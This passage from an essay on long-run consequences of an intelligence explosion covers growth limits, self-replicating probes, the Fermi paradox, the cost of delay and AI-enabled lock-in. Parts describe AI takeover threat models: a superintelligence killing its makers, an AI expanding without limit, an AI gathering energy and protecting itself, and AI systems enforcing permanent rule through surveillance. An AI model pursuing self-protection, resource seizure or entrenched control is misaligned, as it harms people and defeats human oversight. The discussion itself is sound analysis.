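*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical work as the bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is that movement and perception, which are easy for people, are harder for machines than reasoning. In the paper's worked example, AI automates mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and that the supply of computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock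 of AI chips recently has, mental work would be automated after about 2 years and physical work after about 15. Chip production may not keep growing that fast. Still, the example shows only that physical work could be automated later than mental work, and doesn't establish that it will take most of a century.

### Forty-four doublings

Energy use gives a rough idea of how far an industrial explosion could go. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 19 trillion times as much, or 44 doublings. Ord puts human energy use at 12 terawatts, which adds less than one doubling. The table uses his estimates for the sunlight reaching Earth and the light of the whole Milky Way.

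| Energy use equal to | Doublings from today | At 3% growth a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 310 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | About 1,000 years | 44 years | Under 4 years |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 81 | 1,900 years | 81 years | Under 7 years |

Ordinary growth in energy use would therefore also reach the Sun's total output if it could continue for a thousand years. An explosion would reach that limit far sooner but would not raise it.

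The evidence for an explosion becomes much weaker further down the table. Binder's figures describe American industry on Earth, and he expects his assumption of unchanging technology to fail within a few doublings. After about 13 doublings, an economy that runs on sunlight would have to collect most of its energy in space, and nobody has data on how fast industry could grow there.

The last row is impossible in the times given. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect the light of all its stars within 1,900 years, let alone seven.

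### Dismantling a planet

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using the resources of a single solar system. They considered technology that known physics allows but nobody has built. Their two main assumptions are that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task people can. They did not assume an intelligence explosion, and thought the necessary AI might take up to a few thousand years to develop.

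The first step is to collect the Sun's energy. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and launch material into space. Factories turn half of this material into thin mirrors, which orbit the Sun and concentrate its light on power stations. The stations beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with mirrors about half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

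The speed of this loop is limited by the time needed to process material and move mirrors into place, not by energy. On their figures, a mirror collects enough energy in about three days to lift the material for another mirror of the same size, even if only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. But they allow five years for processing the material and positioning the new mirror. If this took 50 years, dismantling Mercury would take roughly two centuries. The plan could therefore still work with long delays, but not if the machines were unable to do the work without people.

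### Probes to other galaxies

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses local material to build more equipment, including copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They cite the acorn as a precedent, since an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree, which then makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the replicator's weight is 500 tonnes, based on a detailed 1980 design that would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

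Large fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes, so the probes only need to carry fuel for braking. That fuel weighs far more than the replicator itself. To stop from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket, a probe must start out about a million times as heavy as the replicator, and faster probes need better fuel.

| | 50% of light speed | 80% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
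|---|---|---|---|
| Braking method | Nuclear fission | Nuclear fusion | Antimatter |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance (billion light years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the launch energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

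The collectors capture a third of the Sun's output, and half of that energy is lost during launch. Even so, the most energy-intensive version with small replicators takes only the six hours in the paper's title. On arrival, each replicator would build its own solar collectors and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Settling nearly every star within reach would take only two or three generations of replicators, though the journeys would last billions of years.

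The energy calculation does not show whether anyone would want to do this. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one determined group would be enough, because the launch would take a shrinking share of a growing civilisation's energy. Some groups might want to fill the universe with people, and others might want to escape their rulers. Rulers might send probes first to stop those trying to escape. The argument is convincing for a civilisation in which many groups control their own energy, but less so if a single authority controls all the energy and does not want to expand.

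### Where the design could fail

Several assumptions support these figures, and some matter much more than others.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Machines can copy themselves from raw rock | The whole plan fails, because nobody could build the collectors or use the material at the destination |
| A replicator can weigh 30 grams | Collecting the launch energy could take thousands of years instead of hours, which is still short compared with the journey |
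| Launchers can reach at least half the speed of light | Far fewer galaxies are within reach |
| Braking rockets get nearly all the available energy from their fuel | Probes become too heavy to launch, unless they can brake some other way |
| There is very little dust between galaxies | Collisions destroy almost all the probes on long journeys |
| A probe still works after billions of years | Only nearby galaxies are within reach, or none |

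Armstrong and Sandberg regard rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of their design. If a fission rocket released only a quarter as much energy from its fuel as they assume, the probe would have to weigh about 30 million tonnes instead of 35 tonnes. The probe might be able to brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field instead of using a rocket, but they chose not to rely on this.

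A speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. For the most distant galaxies, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive, and they assume 40 would be sent to be safe. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 800 trillion, probes per galaxy.

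The shape of the probe matters just as much, because the collision calculation assumes that a probe folds up into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the long flight. This might be possible for a 5-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long, even if made entirely of uranium. The heavier probes would need a shield or a route with even less dust. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible shields but don't include them in the design.

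The antimatter version also assumes that factories can make antimatter with little waste, which is far beyond what people can do today. The case for reaching some other galaxies is therefore stronger than the case for reaching four billion of them. Reaching some still requires self-copying machines that last a very long time, but not the highest speeds or the longest journeys.

### The size of the reachable universe

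Ord's figure of about 20 billion reachable galaxies is much higher than any in the table because he considers the limit set by light. He also includes fainter galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out. Their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. For a probe launched at half the speed of light, this roughly halves the distance it can cover. A probe that stopped at galaxies along the way and accelerated again could avoid most of this loss, but at a tenth of the speed of light it could still reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can.

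Not all the matter within reach would be useful, because about 98 per cent of it is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies.

The reachable universe shrinks as space expands. About three galaxies slip out of range every year, but this is only about one part in five billion of the total volume. Ord calculates how much a delay in setting out would lose:

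| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies in our own group |

A later section considers whether these losses are a reason to hurry.

All these numbers assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. But *ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence that dark energy changes over time, based on measurements of more than 20 million galaxies by DESI, a project that maps the universe, combined with other data. The evidence is strong, at three to four sigma, but below the five sigma that physicists usually require for a discovery. There is also reason to be cautious about the best-fitting model, because it would mean that we live at a very special time, just after dark energy suddenly appeared and then faded.

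In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is weakening. In one model they tested, the data favour a future in which the universe might eventually collapse. If dark energy faded without a collapse, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach, whereas a collapse would limit the time available for travel. The figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies could therefore change greatly, but this would barely affect how fast industry could grow around the Sun.

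### Why explosive growth ends in space

Suppose settlers spread from the Sun in every direction at a fixed speed v. After t years, they occupy a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)π(vt)³. The volume grows with the cube of time, so its proportional growth rate is 3/t per year, whatever the speed.

| Years since expansion began | Growth in territory per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
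| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

After only a century, territory grows no faster in percentage terms than the world economy does now. Ships twice as fast give the settlers eight times as much space at every date, but the same growth rate. The real rate would fall even sooner, because most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick. Once settlers had filled its thickness, they could expand only sideways, and their growth rate would be about 2/t. Beyond the galaxy, the expansion of space would eventually stop their territory from growing.

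A civilisation could also grow by using its existing resources more efficiently, but this has limits too. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. According to Ord, matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much as a star does. That gain is only about six doublings, or six years of growth at Binder's pace. Computers could do far more calculations with the same energy in a much colder universe, but this would mean waiting hundreds of billions of years and then running them extremely slowly.

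If energy use doubled every year until it matched the Sun's total output, the explosion would last 44 years. Even probes that left at the speed of light on the first day would have passed at most a couple of thousand of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars by the end.

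## What the absence of visible aliens implies

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. By most estimates, a civilisation could settle the Milky Way in around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A single early civilisation could have filled it long ago, yet nobody has seen any sign of one, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that probes able to cross between galaxies make the paradox harder to resolve, because civilisations in millions of other galaxies could also have reached us by now.

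The paradox applies directly to forecasts about AI. If civilisations commonly build self-improving AI, and such AI commonly expands at close to the speed of light and uses the energy it finds, parts of the sky should look altered. But Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, cite a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. There are four main explanations:

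- Civilisations are rare.
- They end before they expand.
- They survive but do not expand, or they expand without being visible.
- They are expanding but have not reached us yet.

### How few expanding civilisations would be enough

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how often expansions would have to start in order to fill the universe by now. If X is the average number of expansions that should have reached a galaxy by today, the chance that none has reached it is e^(−X). Expansions therefore fill half the universe when X is about 0.69. If they start ten times as often, X rises to about 6.9 and they fill 99.9 per cent.

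| Speed of expansion | Earliest possible start | Share of galaxies that must start an expansion to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 1 million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 in 1 billion |

Speed matters so much because the volume an expansion covers grows with the cube of its speed. The model assumes that every expansion continues indefinitely and leaves no room for new civilisations like ours.

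### Civilisations may be rare

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

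"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which a star's chance of producing a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for each factor gives a star a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

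The most uncertain factor in the Drake equation is how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent it with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. They then calculate how different observations should change the chance that we are alone.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
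|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-spanning civilisation in the survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations generally spread once they appear, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts that. The range of 50 orders of magnitude is also a judgement. But when Sandberg and colleagues recombined other researchers' published guesses, they still found a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Rarity is therefore a good explanation for the absence of visible aliens, and it requires no assumptions about what AI does.

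The absence of visible aliens is weak evidence about our own future, because it should lower our estimates most for the factors we know least about. In these calculations, the median chance that life begins on a suitable planet falls by a factor of up to 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. The absence would be stronger evidence about our future if scientists learned that life begins easily, perhaps by finding that it had started independently elsewhere in the solar system.

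### Civilisations may be destroyed by their own AI

A Great Filter is a barrier that stops almost all lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation visible across space. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that this barrier is AI. He argues that superintelligence may take decades to develop, whereas self-sufficient settlements on other planets may take centuries. Civilisations would therefore face the danger while still living on one planet. AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus.

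Garrett estimates that civilisations remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions, the galaxy produces one such civilisation per century, so only one or two would be detectable at any time. That fits the failure to detect radio signals, but the failure is only weak evidence for the estimate, because the searches so far would probably have found nothing even if the galaxy had many more civilisations.

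A more serious difficulty is that an AI that destroyed its makers might then expand and become visible itself. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well adapted to space. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, lists an AI accident as one possible cause of expansion, since a crude goal might give a self-improving system no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. Garrett's proposal therefore explains the absence of visible aliens only if the AI also perishes, perhaps in a nuclear war, or does not expand.

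The filter would also have to stop almost every civilisation. On Kipping's figures, if every galaxy had produced just one civilisation and 99.9999 per cent of them had failed, the survivors could still fill half the universe by expanding at a tenth of the speed of light.

### Civilisations may turn inward, wait or stay quiet

The futurist John Smart argues that advanced minds turn inward, building ever smaller and denser computers and finding less of interest in the outside universe, until they disappear from view into something like a black hole. Olson doesn't dispute that many civilisations might turn inward. But the few that expanded would end up with almost all the resources, so they would determine what the universe looks like.

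*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers a different reason why civilisations might stay at home, arguing that they may be unable to sustain exponential growth. This is a good reason to doubt that they would fill a galaxy through rapid doublings, but a frontier can advance at a steady speed without exponential growth.

Another possibility is that civilisations are waiting for a colder universe. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković therefore suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing by saving its energy for the distant future. It might explore and gather resources early, then shut down until the universe had cooled.

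*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) objects that this calculation assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy, or disorder, only by releasing heat into the cold background of space. Today's universe contains plenty of matter that is far from maximum disorder and could absorb the entropy instead. Erasing one bit this way uses up one bit of order, whatever the background temperature, so waiting brings no such gain and the main motive for the long sleep disappears. Even a civilisation with another reason to wait would want to collect matter first, before the expansion of space carried it out of reach.

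Machines might also spread without visibly changing the galaxies they enter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of visible aliens rules out only conspicuous expansion, and recommends searching for small artefacts as well as for galaxies with unusual energy use. Few such searches have taken place, so quiet expansion remains possible. But it fits poorly with forecasts in which AI turns nearly all the matter within reach into computers, which should produce a lot of waste heat.

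### Civilisations may not have reached us yet

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, propose that expanding civilisations are common across the universe as a whole but start very far apart. Their model has three parameters:

- **How steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time.** If life must pass n very unlikely steps, the chance of passing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ.
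- **How often expanding civilisations appear.** They assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
- **How fast they expand.** They infer this from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky.

The paper estimates n, the number of very unlikely steps, from the history of the Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Very unlikely steps tend to be evenly spaced if they all happen in time, so n steps should leave average gaps of 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies about 12 steps, while the 1.1 billion habitable years that remain imply about four. The paper uses 6 as its middle estimate. With six steps, doubling the available time makes it 64 times as likely that they all happen.

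Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets are habitable, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after us, which makes humanity's early appearance surprising. Hanson and colleagues explain it by arguing that once expanding civilisations have taken all the space, no new ones can arise in empty surroundings, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live early.

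The inference about speed also depends on where observers remain. Suppose an expansion starts a billion light years away. Ignoring the stretching of space, settlers travelling at half the speed of light arrive a billion years after their light does, so observers here have that long to see them coming. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning lasts only about ten million years. Fast expansions are therefore hard to see, because settlers have already reached most of the places that their light has reached. Hanson and colleagues conclude that civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

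"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If that is right, a civilisation from Earth would get far fewer than the 20 billion galaxies within the event horizon, because others would claim the rest first.

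The argument from humanity's early date is the weakest part of the model. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea that evolution depends on a few very unlikely steps. Humanity's date is also less surprising if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. If there are six such steps (n = 6) and no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, almost a tenth of all civilisations could appear before humanity, so its date would not be extraordinary.

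We also can't infer how full the universe is from our existence. Even if expansions had filled 99.9 per cent of it, people like us would be in the remainder. Some philosophers think we should favour hypotheses that imply more observers like us. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the rate at which expansions start, the number still in empty space is proportional to X × e^(−X), where X is proportional to that rate and e^(−X) is the fraction of space still empty. This number is greatest when X is 1, so the principle favours a universe about 63 per cent full. Philosophers disagree about the principle, so this result only weakly supports Hanson and colleagues.

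Olson's model shows why telescopes may not settle the question either. He treats expansion as a set of spheres that start at random places and grow until they fill space, like bubbles in boiling water, and he includes a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the matter around them. If the probes are fast and the delay is long, an expansion is almost impossible to see from outside. Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) finds that his modelling is consistent both with expanding civilisations that we cannot observe and with there being none at all.

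### What the silence can reveal about takeoff speed

The absence of visible aliens is evidence about whether civilisations expand visibly, but almost none about how quickly their AI improved beforehand. Olson treats the development of the most advanced technology as sudden on cosmic timescales, and says that a slower path should not change his basic conclusion. Hanson and colleagues allow up to about ten million years between our stage and the start of expansion. If one civilisation takes a month to reach superintelligence and another takes a thousand years, the second falls at most a thousand light years behind, which is a millionth of a distance of a billion light years.

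The sky would be just as puzzling if self-improvement always fizzled out, because older civilisations could still have reached the stars more slowly.

Takeoff speed could matter more for radio signals and other traces of technology like ours. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) assumes that a civilisation is detectable only while its technology improves by a factor of about a million, after which it uses methods we can't recognise. That takes about 20 doublings, so a civilisation is detectable for 2,000 years if its technology doubles every century, but only 20 years if it doubles every year. On his optimistic assumption of one new civilisation per century, the galaxy would contain about 20 detectable civilisations in the slow case and 0.2 in the fast one.

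A lack of signals would therefore slightly favour fast takeoffs if we knew how often civilisations arise, but our uncertainty about that is vastly larger than the hundredfold difference between Garrett's two cases. His argument also doesn't apply to a civilisation that captures the light of whole galaxies, because its waste heat would remain detectable no matter how quickly its AI had improved.

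## Does the speed of the start matter to the distant future?

A civilisation that takes a thousand years to develop superintelligence faces the same physical limits as one that takes a month. Light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a delay of 1,000 years is only 1 per cent of the shortest possible crossing time. The speed of the start can therefore greatly affect the distant future only if it changes who sets out or what they want.

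### The cost of waiting

In absolute numbers, the loss from any delay looks enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. A computer running on one star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. A more cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans at ten billion per star, still gives more than ten trillion fewer lives for each second of delay.

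Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can probably change the starting date by only years or decades. If a civilisation could use the resources for a billion years, raising its chance of ever doing so by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million extra years of use. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point justifies a delay of over ten million years.

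This conclusion holds even if preventing extinction is worth much less than assumed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that if humans died out, another species might evolve and rebuild civilisation, or aliens might eventually settle our part of space. He suggests this could make preventing extinction worth, for example, 75 per cent less. Even then, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 2.5 million years.

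The share of reachable galaxies lost is similarly small. At three galaxies a year, a thousand-year delay loses about 3,000 out of 20 billion. Nearly all the loss happened before there were any people. Ord calculates that light leaving at the Big Bang could have reached galaxies now 62.9 billion light years away, almost four times today's limit. About 98 per cent of the volume within that distance is already out of range. If other civilisations are also expanding, a late start gives them more territory, but a thousand-year delay would move the eventual border by less than a thousand light years.

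According to the online entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use that phrase for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. Bostrom's figures measure only the value lost by expanding late. A late start loses a tiny share of the possible value, but a failed one could lose all of it.

The argument also depends on counting possible future lives as much as present ones. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about a twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, and the distant future would hardly matter. Some people think we have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom accepts that speed matters much more on this view. If people alive today have even a small chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement, they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

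### Powerful AI with or without an explosion

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith gave a different reason on his blog Noahpinion for caring less about an explosion. He argued that AI will look like a god within our lifetimes even at its present steady pace. He also argued that slowing AI down wouldn't prevent an explosion, if one is possible. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he didn't believe governments could achieve one. He quoted Vinge's argument from 1993 that a law against such machines merely ensures that someone else builds them first.

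Smith adds that even steady progress in AI might not feel steady. Companies often ignore a technology until it is good enough to adopt, and productivity then rises quickly where they adopt it. Someone watching the economy might find it hard to tell a series of these jumps from an intelligence explosion.

This is a good argument that both paths lead to very powerful AI, but it doesn't show that they lead to the same future. Smith himself says that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, might catch up if progress is steady. In an explosion, that research would fall behind immediately, and the superintelligent AI would choose its own aims. In August 2026, introducing an essay by Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he wrote that a slowdown could allow time for better alignment and tighter security at biology laboratories. A few years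 could be a large share of the time people have to prepare, even though they are trivial compared with the lifetime of a galaxy.

### Who is ahead, and how long they have to decide

A fast start makes it easier for the leader to gain the decisive advantage Bostrom described. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes control.

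The balance of power at that moment could also decide who owns space, since the first claims to star systems might last indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, most would go to whoever was strongest when settlement became possible. An auction would favour the richest. Even a carefully designed allocation system could make a mistake permanent.

Speed also leaves less time to learn by trial and error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and believed that the American government would have chosen a very different and much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. thezvi thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027, and has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that soon.

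### How an arrangement could last for millions of years

These advantages would not affect the distant future if they faded after a few centuries, as political power usually has. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make them last. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Governments have fallen because their leaders died, their supporters changed sides or foreigners invaded. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, for example. An institution run by AGI could avoid all these dangers if it had first become much stronger than its rivals.

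The institution would begin by preserving its aims. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. AGI would let the institution store a whole mind that understood its aims, and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult case came up. It could also store several copies of each bit of data and use the value that most of them share. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of eleven about once in 2.3 billion. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world and eventually through space.

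Even with perfect storage, an AI can change its aims as it learns. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its AI workers to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders, to check that the order didn't affect their decision. If a particular argument kept changing their aims, a very cautious institution could keep them from ever hearing it. That might end progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

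Finally, the institution would enforce its rule. Loyal AI systems would run the army, the police and the power stations, so nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike. It could afford to assign an AI to watch each possible opponent. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall. The institution might also have to stop opponents from leaving for space and building a rival there.

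MacAskill adds that rulers might not need to force anyone to obey. If the technology had existed, Stalin could have lived on as a computer program and filled the army and police with copies of himself. A future dictator could design citizens who sincerely support the government.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the danger of meeting aliens. They are least sure that AI systems would keep their aims while continuing to learn. Someone would also have to solve the alignment problem first. A dominant institution would face an easier version of that problem because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban competing AIs.

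### Lock-in without an explosion

AI at roughly human level would be enough to make lock-in possible, so a slow takeoff could end in it too. If society has the same small chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent within a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent within ten thousand. A slow start gives people more time to think before that happens, but doesn't guarantee that they will avoid it.

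A fast start makes early lock-in more likely because it gives leaders a reason to seek stability. If AI speeds up technology and politics, a ruler could face several lifetimes of wars and upheavals within a few years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders might have to make society much more stable just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had set up the necessary surveillance and control, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort.

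A government could secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". If each term is twice as long as the last and the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every term, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and is almost certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The first leaders would therefore only need to reduce the risk quickly enough in each term, and wouldn't need technology that could protect them for a million years.

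### Rivals, changing values and distance

Rivals might catch up before anyone could build such an institution. An early lead in space, for example, may be less secure than it looks. On a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket enters service. They considered whether the country could use that lead to keep others out of space, and how its rivals might fight back. Nobody can yet say who would win. Competition makes rule by one group less likely, but if several powers survived, they could still lock in a lasting arrangement, either because none could conquer the others or because they had built AI systems to enforce a treaty.

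Values might also change from within. Finnveden and colleagues admit that if careful reflection leads all societies to similar moral conclusions, their argument fails for any institution willing to reflect. Early differences would then fade, and the speed of the start would matter much less. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Immortality alone is therefore unlikely to make anyone's rule permanent. Their argument depends much more on whether AI could prevent coups, revolts and wars.

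Distance makes central control impossible, because signals from remote colonies take many thousands of years to reach home or, as Olson calculated, never do. Finnveden and colleagues answer that colonies wouldn't need orders if every expedition carried the same stored aims and agreed rules for settling disputes when colonies met. An institution whose only aim was survival could also stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take years. Distance is therefore a weaker objection to a set of colonies with shared aims than to an empire run from Earth, but those colonies would have to interpret new situations in the same way for millions of years without checking with one another.

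### What anyone can know in advance

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that the models people use to predict the future stop working once greater-than-human minds exist. Smith (2025) makes a similar point in *My thoughts on AI safety*, where he says that people wondering what a superintelligence would do are like ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills in 2025.

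One reply is that physics constrains every mind, so some facts about the next hundred billion years are easier to predict than the politics of the next ten. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, the cosmic event horizon lies at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light from galaxies at that distance arrives with 2.8 times its original wavelength. If dark energy stays constant, astronomers can therefore tell from a galaxy's light whether a probe leaving today could ever reach it. Greater intelligence would not change the answer unless our physics is wrong.

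Others reply that we can predict some of a superintelligence's actions from goals that are useful for almost any purpose. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without foreseeing the champion's moves. Similarly, we might predict that a powerful AI will gather energy and protect itself without knowing how. But the beginner knows that the champion wants to win, while we don't know whether future AI systems will have large, lasting goals at all. Predictions based on such goals are therefore much less certain than those based on physics.

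| Prediction | Main support | How well founded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaving Earth now will get further than about 16.5 billion light years | Relativity and measurements of the universe's expansion | Well founded, if dark energy stays constant |
| A delay of 1,000 years loses a negligible share of the reachable galaxies | Arithmetic from the same measurements | Well founded, on the same condition |
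| Very powerful AI will seek matter and energy in space | Such resources help with almost any large goal | Plausible, but depends on what AI systems want |
| Some institution or set of values will last for millions of years | Copying, error correction and enforcement by AI | Possible in principle, but untested |
| One group will rule, rather than many | The speed of growth, the spread of ideas and political choices | Poorly founded |
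| A particular ruler or set of values will prevail | Guesses about people and machines that don't yet exist | Almost no foundation |

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. This is a personal judgement about how much will be settled, not whether the outcome will be good or bad. Even someone sure that an early choice would last might not know whether it was good. A technology that abolished death, for example, could keep either a tyrant or a reformer in power for a very long time.
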